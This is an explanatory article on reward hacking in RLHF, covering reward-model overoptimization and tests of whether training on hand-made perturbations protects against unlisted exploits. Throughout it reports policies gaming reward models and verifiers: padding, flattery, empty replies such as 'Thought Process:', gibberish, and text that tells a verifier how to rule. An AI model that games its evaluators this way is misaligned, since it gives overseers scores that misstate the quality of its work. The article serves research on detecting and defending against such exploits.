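# Anticipated and unanticipated exploits when reward models are trained on hand-designed perturbations

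## Reward models, exploits and lists of perturbations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Third, they train the language model to score well on a *reward model*, a separate network, fitted to those comparisons, that returns a single number for any prompt and response. The language model being trained is called the *policy*.

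The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the people who made the comparisons. An *exploit* is a pattern in responses, such as padding or flattery, that raises the reward model's score without raising quality. A common defense is to list such patterns in advance, produce spoiled responses that show each one, and train the reward model to score them lower. Researchers disagree about how much this protects against exploits that nobody listed.

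### Fitting a reward model

Most preference reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where *r* is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

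A one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted on its own.

Developers build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model, which produces one number, the score $r$. They then train the whole model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected. The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and it contains no term for the reason behind the choice. If chosen responses contain more bulleted lists than rejected ones, scoring bulleted lists higher lowers the loss, whether or not the lists influenced the annotators.

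Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such accidents in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a data collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5 percent of the time. Some of that preference is presumably real, since people do like lists. But the reward models trained on the collection favored surface features much more than people did. In pairs made to differ mainly in one feature, the feature's presence had an average correlation, across five features, of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

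### Training a policy on the score

The usual training objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of their log probability under the policy minus their log probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For example, drawing 1,000 responses from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats from that model.

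The optimal policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that one response in a thousand shows some exploit, that the exploit adds two points to the score, and that all other responses score alike. With β at 1, the exploit's share rises to about 0.7 percent. With β at 0.2, it rises to about 96 percent. Real training only approaches this solution, but the example shows why a flaw that hardly anyone would notice in ordinary responses can fill the output of a trained policy.

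### Recognizing overoptimization

Researchers cannot detect an exploit from the reward model's score alone, because exploits and real improvements both raise it. They need a measure of quality that they trust more, called the *gold reward*, which may come from people, a stronger model or an outside benchmark. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training when the reward model's score still rises while the gold reward falls.

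Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this measurable by replacing the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels, then trained policies on the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. This score, the gold reward, rose to a peak and then fell. It followed $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the smaller reward model. More comparison data gave a higher gold reward and a milder decline. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping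 the run early. The researchers warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

Training a reward model on more data lets a policy move further safely, but only slightly further. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model, and confirmed in experiments, that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The sensible *K* therefore grows like the logarithm of *M*, so doubling the data adds on the order of 0.7 nats. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no prior knowledge of the responses' quality. Designers who train on hand-made exploits deliberately break that assumption, hoping to get more from each pair.

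Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write a counselor's replies, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The policy's score from the reward model rose throughout the run, but its score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of a parallel run on short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

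A language model assigned the gold reward in that experiment, so its errors could explain the fall. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed the same fall. This makes that explanation less likely, though the three models may well make some of the same mistakes.

### Corrupted pairs and perturbation families

A *corrupted pair* is a training pair made of a response and an altered copy, where the label depends only on how the copy was made. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the answer is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The altered copy reads "What a wonderful question! You obviously care about cooking. About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The copy adds only flattery, so the original is labeled as better. No annotator has to look at the pair, and a designer can produce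 thousands like it overnight.

The reliability of the label depends on the quality of the alteration. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the ideal alteration as a function that changes one feature of a response and leaves everything else that matters unchanged. A language model asked to make a text more technical will also change its length and tone. For their test pairs, they therefore had the model rewrite the altered copy to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites, so that both contained the side effects of rewriting. For training, they used a looser method, pairing the chosen response from an existing comparison with a deliberately worsened version of the rejected one. That label is safer because the rejected response was already the worse of the two, but for the same reason a reward model can often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the alteration.

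Designers can also be wrong about which changes make a response worse. Before the corrective training, the reward models favored list formatting about as often as people did. Training them against it made them favor lists less often than people did, and their disagreement with people on that feature rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent.

Other labels are possible. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make copies of answers that are worse or better in one real quality, such as factual accuracy. They also attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. They reason that neither answer is useful there, so any remaining difference between them should not affect the score.

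A *perturbation family* is a set of designer-written rules or prompts that alter responses in named ways to make pairs like these for training or testing. The family used by Bharadwaj and colleagues has five members: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. *HARVE* (2026) uses a longer list of 13 patterns for its test set, RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 matched pairs. Nobody claims that such lists are complete, and *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on reworded and otherwise transformed inputs, acknowledges among its limitations that there are always more varieties to try.

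### What counts as new

An exploit is *anticipated* if at least one perturbation on the list in use was written to represent it, and *unanticipated* if none was. The classification therefore depends on the list. Length is the best-known exploit in the field, but it is unanticipated for a team whose list omits it. Opening with "Okay" is unanticipated relative to the five features above, and becomes anticipated once someone adds a rule for it. The classification doesn't depend on whether training worked, so a reward model may still reward an anticipated exploit after training.

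It is useful to grade unanticipated exploits by their distance from the list. If the list contains only opening compliments and padding, "Few people think to ask this" is a *new surface form*, the same flattery in words that the training pairs did not contain. A reply that compliments the user after each of a dozen padded sentences is a *new combination or strength* of listed exploits. A reply that attributes the ten minutes to a nonexistent egg-safety agency is a *new kind*, since nothing on the list resembles it. Strictly, the reworded compliment was anticipated, because the rule against compliments was meant to cover all of them. In practice people report such cases as new, and a separate grade distinguishes them from the other unanticipated exploits.

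The remedies also differ. More varied wording in the training pairs should deal with a new surface form of a listed exploit, while a new combination calls for pairs that mix or exaggerate the listed exploits. Someone has to discover a new kind of exploit before it can be added to the list. So when a researcher reports that a policy "found something new", the list may have been incomplete, or the reward model may just have learned the examples and missed the pattern behind them.

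In a follow-up experiment, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read the counseling policy's output during training and describe the bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. It produced 20 descriptions. They built about 15,000 pairs against those habits, retrained the reward model on them, and used it to train a policy. Overoptimization came back, and the same procedure now gave 15 descriptions, which they call "mostly different" from the earlier ones.

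The two lists look more alike than that. Around ten of the 15 exploits on the second list have a close counterpart among the original 20. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same title, and two entries on the second list repeat the earlier exploit of restating a client's words before asking a question. Perhaps five are new kinds, most clearly the curt sign-offs such as "Talk soon." Most of the original descriptions were about excess length, so the retraining may have encouraged these sign-offs. The second list doesn't give rates, so it doesn't distinguish old exploits that barely survived from those that flourished. Still, the experiment is better evidence that retraining failed to remove the listed exploits than that the policy kept finding new ones.

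Any such count also depends on how broadly the items on the list are worded. Twelve of the original 20 descriptions mention added length. A designer who had listed "verbosity" could call all twelve anticipated, but one who had listed only long explanations of breathing exercises could call nearly all of them new.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) separate new exploits from known ones more carefully than most. Their policies looked for loopholes in simulated regulations rather than in a learned reward model, but their counting method also applies to reward models. They removed near-duplicates, then had a language model check each remaining strategy against a fixed list of known loopholes. For rules drawn from real history, only 12.8 percent of strategies matched nothing on the list, compared with 34.2 percent for invented rules and 32.6 percent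 for fictional versions of them. The checking model agreed with people's settled verdicts on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The two people who labeled those pairs had agreed with each other on 83 percent, which indicates how hard it can be to tell a new loophole from a known one.

### Two claims

Two claims about lists of perturbations run through this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

One claim is that training on a list of perturbations removes only the exploits that the list covers. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar idea in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* when they criticize existing defenses as largely static and say that some merely target known biases. Wang and colleagues likewise call ad-hoc patches insufficient. Srivastava and colleagues share the worry about lists of superficial features, but they say that training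 on changes to real qualities, together with their tie-labeled pairs, makes a reward model less sensitive to a much larger set of superficial features that nobody named. If they are right, the claim is false for at least some ways of writing the list. The direct test uses a *held-out family*, a kind of perturbation that designers keep out of training and use only to see whether protection carries over.

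The other claim is that adding each newly found exploit to the list eventually leaves no exploits worth using. Practitioners often work as if this were true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers who catch an exploit to return to the last clean version of the policy, double β, and add the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. A *patching round* is one cycle of finding exploits, adding data or rules against them, and attacking the result again.

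The claim is defensible because it covers only exploits "worth exploiting." In the arithmetic above, an exploit that added two points came to dominate the policy at one value of β and stayed below one percent at another. Patching can therefore succeed while thousands of exploits remain, if each adds too little to the score or is too rare in the starting model for training to amplify it. The claim fails if large exploits keep turning up as fast as designers remove them. Liu and colleagues report that their cycle of loopholes and patches did not settle down. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks for AI agents that found exploits in 22 percent of them. A single task often had several kinds of exploit, so blocking one could leave others open. Both results concern written rules or checking programs, and a learned reward model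 may behave differently because a corrupted pair changes its scores for many responses outside that pair.

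## Writing the list and checking that it removes what it names

A team has to show that training on listed exploits protects against those exploits before asking whether it also protects against unlisted ones. The first should be easier to show, but published results on it are mixed.

### From a list to training pairs

Some of the best candidates for a list are exploits from failed training runs, because a policy has already found them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies on math problems with a *verifier*, a model or program that compares a response with a reference answer and returns a yes-or-no verdict as the reward. One policy learned to get a yes with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The researchers expanded these two exploits into a list of 13 by adding patterns such as web markup and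 opening claims that the answer is correct. Designers can also take known biases from earlier research, or ask a language model for suggestions, as Baldo and colleagues did with their counseling policy.

Some candidates are not worth writing training pairs for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, argues that an error matters only if the policy can reach its trigger. In the cases it describes, an error triggered by "python" drove the policy's success rate from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. With an error triggered by the opener "Certainly", the rate leveled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. Designers can therefore sample responses from the starting policy and prioritize the candidates that appear, though a small sample will miss rare ones.

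The designer then writes a generator for each exploit, which may be a simple rule or a prompt for a language model. To add length, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen a response without changing anything else. They altered only comparisons in which neither response already showed the feature. But the paper's example of a vague rewrite also breaks a prose answer into points with headings, so a reward model trained on such pairs might learn to dislike headings. The published prompt for undoing list formatting is identical to the prompt for undoing flattery, which may be just a copying error in the appendix.

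Because the generator fixes the label, someone has to check that the alteration did what it was meant to do. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tests models that score the individual steps of a solution, excludes a pair if a supposedly harmless edit changed the meaning, if the intended corruption isn't clearly present, or if a reviewer finds some other difference. *HARVE* describes a more labor-intensive check. Two attorneys drafted or revised the legal questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini spoiled the answers, and three law students reviewed every pair. The spoiled answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the originals, so they could not be identified by length, though a rewriting model may leave subtler patterns that a reward model can learn as a shortcut.

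There is no agreed number of pairs to add, and published choices range from about 20 per exploit to 20,000 for a single family. Testing the reward model before training helps to decide which exploits the pairs should cover. In *Reward Under Attack*, changing the numbers in a solution lowered one model's score by 0.85 on average and another's by 0.45. Hallucinated content lowered the first model's score by 0.78 but the second's by only 0.15, so the second has much more to learn from pairs about hallucination.

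The variety of training strings can matter more than their number. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retrained a verifier called Omni-Judge to reject short strings that had won undeserved approval, then tested it on strings from other model families. Before retraining, those test strings fooled it 30 percent of the time. Training on ten strings from nine classes of exploit lowered the rate to 4 percent, but training on the ten that had worked on the most questions raised it to 98 percent. Fifty strings, 41 of them from just two classes, raised it to almost 100 percent. Five strings gave the lowest rate, about 1 percent, but the verifier then rejected one in six correct answers, which shows why a test of the listed exploits also needs a test of ordinary accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not repeat.

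### Teaching a verifier to reject empty openings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a failed run that trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the open language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as its verifier. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) while its KL divergence surged. On 5,000 separate questions, 94 percent of the trained policy's responses were only the words "Thought Process:". The verifier judged about 90 percent of the policy's responses correct.

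The researchers listed ten responses without content: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the complete answer to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks and measured the *false-positive rate*, the share that a verifier wrongly accepted. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67 percent on average. GPT-4o, which researchers often used as the standard for other verifiers, accepted 15 percent on average and 54 percent in its worst combination of response and benchmark.

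For the corrective training, they sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They had GPT-4o-mini solve each question step by step, kept only the first sentence of the solution, and labeled it "no". A typical example is just "we start by identifying the insured amount". After checking that none of the ten test responses appeared among these sentences, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples.

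Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 12.6 percent of the empty responses. A fairer baseline is an earlier verifier that other researchers had trained from the same model on the original 160,000 examples. That verifier accepted 1.1 percent on average and 11.5 percent at worst. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers to the training data lowered these figures to 0.1 and 2.9 percent. Ordinary verifier training had therefore removed most of the problem, and the truncated answers removed most of the rest.

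Almost all of that remainder was in one benchmark, NaturalReasoning, which consists of open-ended questions. The earlier verifier's average was already 0.1 percent or less on each of the other four. The percentages of NaturalReasoning responses wrongly accepted were as follows.

| Response submitted | Without truncated answers | With truncated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| Period | 1.2 | 0.0 |
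| Comma | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| "Solution" | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| "Solution" in Chinese | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The new verifier was about as accurate as the earlier one, so it was not simply rejecting every answer. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-annotated verdicts, its accuracy was 94.5 percent against the earlier verifier's 95.0, and on the harder version it was 84.4 against 82.5. A version with 32 billion parameters did worse on the empty responses, accepting 3.6 percent on NaturalReasoning, but Zhao and colleagues had no verifier of that size trained without the truncated answers to compare it with.

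Cutting an answer after its first sentence never produces a lone colon or a blank space, so the verifier learned something broader than the sentences it was trained on. But none of the ten test responses contains an answer, so a verifier could reject them all just by checking whether one is present. Zhao and colleagues note that similar cues may appear at the end of a response, for instance in text that purports to check the work, and leave those to future research.

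Li and colleagues tested the published verifier again, on the original ten responses and on a much larger pool of short strings. They counted a question as a failure if the verifier accepted any string in the pool. On the four benchmarks, the failure rate was practically zero for the original ten and between 2 and 10 percent for the larger pool. The earlier verifier, trained without the 20,000 truncated answers, failed on between 2 and 11 percent of questions with the larger pool, so adding those examples made almost no difference there.

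That comparison slightly disadvantages the truncated answers because it omits NaturalReasoning, where they had helped most. The larger pool is also a harsh test because each string replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead appended the strings to a wrong solution, neither verifier accepted any of the resulting responses.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against their new verifier, so they did not show that it would have prevented the original collapse. Li and colleagues did train a policy against a retrained verifier, in their case Qwen3-30B retrained on their own pool of strings. They trained a policy of half a billion parameters on 500 math problems, ten times against the original verifier and ten times against the retrained one. Five of the runs against the original verifier ended with hundreds or thousands of false positives, and none of the runs against the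 retrained one did. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, out of 8,000 responses. This is good evidence that the removal of named exploits can hold up under reinforcement learning, though such a small policy is a weak test.

### Results for preference reward models

A verifier should never accept a colon as an answer, so the right acceptance rate is zero. The right rate is less obvious for features such as length or flattery, because people sometimes prefer the longer or warmer response. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore measured both how often a reward model chose the altered copy and how often its choice disagreed with the majority of three human judges. They trained on 500 to 1,000 altered pairs per feature and tested on 100. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

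| Feature | Choice of the altered copy | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in both columns. After training, the reward models chose longer copies less often, but their agreement with people hardly rose, which suggests that they sometimes rejected longer copies that people preferred. The increases in disagreement on lists and flattery are within the noise of a 100-pair test. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so a designer who measured this before training could have left both off the list.

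Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training on each separately, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 percent. The model trained on all three chose the longer copy 45 percent of the time, down from 60 percent but still above the human rate of 34 percent.

The gains in *HARVE* were smaller. It fine-tuned eight reward models on two mixtures of ordinary comparisons and roughly 20 pairs for each of eight professional patterns. On the three or four patterns where each model had been weakest, the better mixture raised the share of correct choices by an average of about 7 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 17. Five of the eight models still chose wrongly on more than a quarter of the pairs for those patterns.

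Another method produced a larger improvement from the same few examples. For pairs on which a model had preferred the spoiled answer, the researchers averaged the difference between the two answers' internal representations, then removed that direction from the weights of the output layer, which produces the score. This raised correct choices on the weakest patterns by 21 points on average. Fine-tuning may therefore have done poorly more because it had so few pairs to train on than because the exploits are hard to remove.

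A verifier can become more accurate on ordinary answers while becoming easier to exploit, so each exploit needs its own test. Huang and colleagues trained a verifier on labeled verdicts, without any list of exploits. It then accepted 62 percent of correct answers, up from 49, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But opening assurances of correctness fooled it 35 percent of the time, up from 22, and text telling it how to rule fooled it 16 percent of the time, up from 5. When they used it to train a policy, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps while GPT-4o's ratings of the policy's answers fell.

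### Tests drawn from the training generator

*HARVE* used the same prompts to generate its training and test pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues largely did too. Such a test is useful mainly when the reward model fails it, because the fault then lies in the pairs, the labels or the training, and the team can fix it before going further. A pass means the reward model has learned to give this generator's output lower scores on unseen questions. It may have learned to recognize flattery in general, or only the way GPT-4o flatters when asked to.

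The flattery prompt, for example, is an instruction to make a response more agreeable without being "over the top", so the training and test pairs both contain polite, moderate flattery. A policy trained to raise its score has no such instruction, and its flattery may be much stronger than any in the test pairs.

The measurement can also be too narrow. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) measures flattery in one experiment by checking whether responses contain the phrase "Yes, you are right." A policy could score perfectly on this test and still agree with the user with different wording. Zhao and colleagues found that wording is easy to vary when they searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their English openers. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school math problems in one benchmark, about as often as the original sentence had.

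A low average success rate for an exploit can also hide a few strings that succeed nearly every time. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training the verifier cut the success rate of gibberish on their test from 21 to 11 percent, but gibberish was still one of the two main exploits that the policy used against the trained verifier. This is probably because the test averaged over many strings, most of which failed, while the policy could settle on the ones that worked. It therefore makes sense to report the worst result for each exploit as well as the mean, as Zhao and colleagues do.

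### What designers tend to leave out

Most generators make one change at a time, which keeps the labels clear but leaves out combinations. A list of 13 patterns allows 78 pairs and 286 triples, and nobody writes a generator for each. Combinations matter because training rarely reduces an exploit's effect on the score to exactly zero. Suppose a good answer scores one point higher than a bad one, and each of three listed exploits still adds 0.4 points to the bad answer's score. If the effects add, the reward model would pass a test of any one or two exploits but prefer the bad answer when it contains all three.

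*HARVE* provides some indirect evidence on this. It splits each exploit's internal direction into a part shared with general polish and a part specific to the exploit. Removing only the shared part left performance on the weakest patterns about the same, removing only the specific part improved it by 5 points, and removing the whole direction improved it by 17. The paper concludes that the features interact. Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A choice between two answers changes only when the gap between their scores changes sign, and two corrections that are each too small to change the sign can do so together.

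Corrupted pairs are also badly suited to habits that are harmless in one response but a nuisance when every response has them. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the problem was how many counseling replies began with "Okay", which nobody can see in a single pair. Labeling the "Okay" version as worse would be false for most individual replies and could teach the reward model to penalize an ordinary word. Designers can find such habits by counting words and openings across thousands of responses, but the usual method of altering one response at a time does not involve that step.

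A hand-written list can also miss professional conventions, because a habit that is a fault in one field may be a duty in another. One of *HARVE*'s patterns removes necessary caveats from a legal answer. The reward model GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the answer with its caveats higher only 21 percent of the time, although it did well on most of the general patterns and chose correctly on at least 86 percent of pairs with off-topic answers. A designer without legal training might well have listed hedging as an exploit, perhaps under vagueness. Training on pairs built that way could push a reward model further toward legal answers that sound certain and are wrong, and a test on general questions would not detect it.

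Filling such gaps takes people who know the field. Bharadwaj and colleagues hired online workers to judge four of their five features, but they had to judge vagueness themselves because the questions were about research on language processing. Their list also covers only single questions in English, so it has no entry for flattery that builds up over a long conversation as the model agrees with the user slightly more in each reply.

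## Testing whether protection carries over to exploits nobody listed

If training also improves a reward model on a held-out family, the model has learned something more general than the list.

### How the test works

Suppose a team trains a reward model on three perturbation families (flattery, padding and jargon) and holds out a fourth, false citations. Before training, the model prefers the corrupted response in 40 percent of the pairs from each family. After training, it does so in 10 percent of the pairs from the three listed families and 30 percent of the false-citation pairs. Training has removed 75 percent of the errors on the listed families and 25 percent on the held-out one, so about a third of the protection carried over. Proportions are fairer to compare than percentage points because some families start with much less error to remove.

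A drop in errors on a held-out family of exploits needs a control, because designers usually mix corrupted pairs with ordinary comparisons, and the ordinary comparisons may lower those errors by themselves. The result also depends on how different the held-out family is from those on the list. A team can guard against a lucky choice by holding out each family in turn and reporting the worst result.

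Earlier tests of this kind in image recognition gave discouraging results. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks outperformed people on the exact distortion they were trained on, but one trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks against an attack that shifts each pixel by a limited amount, then tested them on six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 roughly matches the best network trained against the attack being tested. A network without this training averaged 14 on the six unforeseen attacks. Moderate training carried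 some protection over to them, raising the average to 42, but the heaviest training lowered it to 32, even as the score against the trained attack rose from 72 to 88.

*HARVE* has the cleanest published comparison for reward models trained on corrupted pairs. It fine-tuned its models on eight professional patterns and none of the five general ones. The general patterns are either answers to a related but different question or polished answers that contain a flaw. Averaged over eight reward models, the better fine-tuning mixture removed about 19 percent of the errors on the professional patterns where each model had been weakest. It removed about 8 percent of the errors on answers to a different question and 6 percent on polished answers. The improvement on the professional patterns was modest, and roughly a third to a half of it carried over to the general ones.

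*HARVE* has no control trained only on ordinary comparisons, so some of the carry-over may come from those comparisons. RM-Mistral's accuracy on off-topic answers fell from 47 to 45 percent with three ordinary comparisons for each corrupted pair, but rose to 58 percent with five.

Protection from editing the output layer, the other method in *HARVE*, carried over less consistently. The edit removed more than half of the errors on the targeted patterns and 17 percent of those on off-topic answers, but slightly increased errors on polished answers. Three of the eight models account for nearly all of the off-topic gain. The paper states that the edit improved performance on untargeted patterns for every model, but its results show a decline for three of them.

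### Training on paraphrases alone

*reWordBench* makes a stronger claim that protection carries over. It takes items from RewardBench, each pairing a better response with a worse one, and applies 28 transformations that should not change which is better. Some are mechanical, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the responses. Others introduce typos or translate the text into Spanish and back. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. Another swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's math items, where the better response happens to always put its final answer in a box and the worse one always puts it under a heading. In one case, this swap cut accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

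The researchers then trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses from open-ended conversations. They had a language model paraphrase every response, and used no other transformation in training. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimized

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

with α set to 10. The second term penalizes any gap between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. For comparison, they trained another model that treated the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, minimizing $(r(x,y)-s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde{y})-s)^2$. The two losses are more alike than they look. The extra-data loss equals twice the squared error of the average score plus half the squared gap between the scores, so it penalizes the gap too, only much more weakly.

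RewardBench has four parts: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations with subtle differences), Safety (when to refuse) and Reasoning (code and math). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model loses under the transformations, with the change from standard training in parentheses.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, standard training | 5.0 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
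| Paraphrase, extra data | 3.1 (−38%) | 6.8 (+3%) | 2.4 (−80%) | 4.9 (0%) |
| Paraphrase, gap penalty | 1.4 (−72%) | 6.4 (−3%) | 3.9 (−67%) | 5.5 (+12%) |
| Other transformations, standard training | 15.9 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 21.9 |
| Other transformations, extra data | 12.7 (−20%) | 13.3 (−22%) | 7.4 (−19%) | 19.3 (−12%) |
| Other transformations, gap penalty | 8.3 (−48%) | 8.9 (−48%) | 5.8 (−36%) | 16.6 (−24%) |

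On Chat, the gap penalty removed 72 percent of the loss from paraphrasing and 48 percent of the loss from other transformations, so about two-thirds of the protection carried over. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, the model became steadier under transformations it had never seen, but it hardly improved or got slightly worse on paraphrasing, which it had trained on. Those gains are hard to describe as protection carrying over from paraphrasing. The penalty may make scores less sensitive to wording of any kind.

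As expected of a less sensitive reward model, this one also missed some real differences. The gap penalty lowered accuracy on the original items by 3.1 points on Chat, 4.2 on Chat Hard, 5.7 on Safety and 1.7 on Reasoning. These drops make the results in the table look better than they are, because a model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. On Chat, the total loss from all transformations shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on transformed items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, accuracy on transformed items also fell, from 75.3 to 73.1 percent, so the loss shrank only because accuracy on the originals fell more.

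Counting errors on transformed items avoids this problem. The gap penalty reduced these errors by 20 percent on Chat, 8 percent on Chat Hard and 9 percent on Reasoning, but increased them by 9 percent on Safety. *reWordBench* suggests that standard accuracy on RewardBench partly reflects overfitting. If so, some of the lost accuracy didn't reflect real ability. This is plausible for math items with boxed answers, but the paper doesn't estimate how much of the loss overfitting explains.

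The benchmark also tests more than exploits. A policy controls only its responses, but several of the transformations change only the prompt, for example by writing it in a simple cipher. Most of the others change both responses in the same way, and a reward model that ranks badly when both answers contain typing errors does not necessarily give typing errors a high score. There is some direct evidence that the regularized model was more useful than the standard one. When the researchers drew 64 responses and kept the one each reward model scored highest, a language model judge preferred the regularized model's picks, with win rates of up to 59 percent across their experiments. The judge had also written the paraphrases, which may have raised the regularized model's win rates.

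### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Some methods try to avoid listing exploits. *RRM* ("robust reward model"), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), starts from the observation that both responses in an ordinary comparison address the prompt, so nothing in the data penalizes a reward model for ignoring the prompt.

RRM addresses this by borrowing responses from other prompts. For example, it can pair answers about boiling an egg with a well-formatted answer about visiting Lisbon that annotators had chosen for a different question. For the egg question, RRM labels both egg answers, even the rejected one, as better than the Lisbon answer. If it pairs the Lisbon answer with another borrowed response, it labels the pair a tie. The formatting that helped the Lisbon answer win its original comparison now also appears in losing responses, as does every other feature that chosen responses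 tend to share, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Each original comparison yields 14 new ones. Most are too easy to be useful for training, so the researchers sampled half of the new comparisons and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

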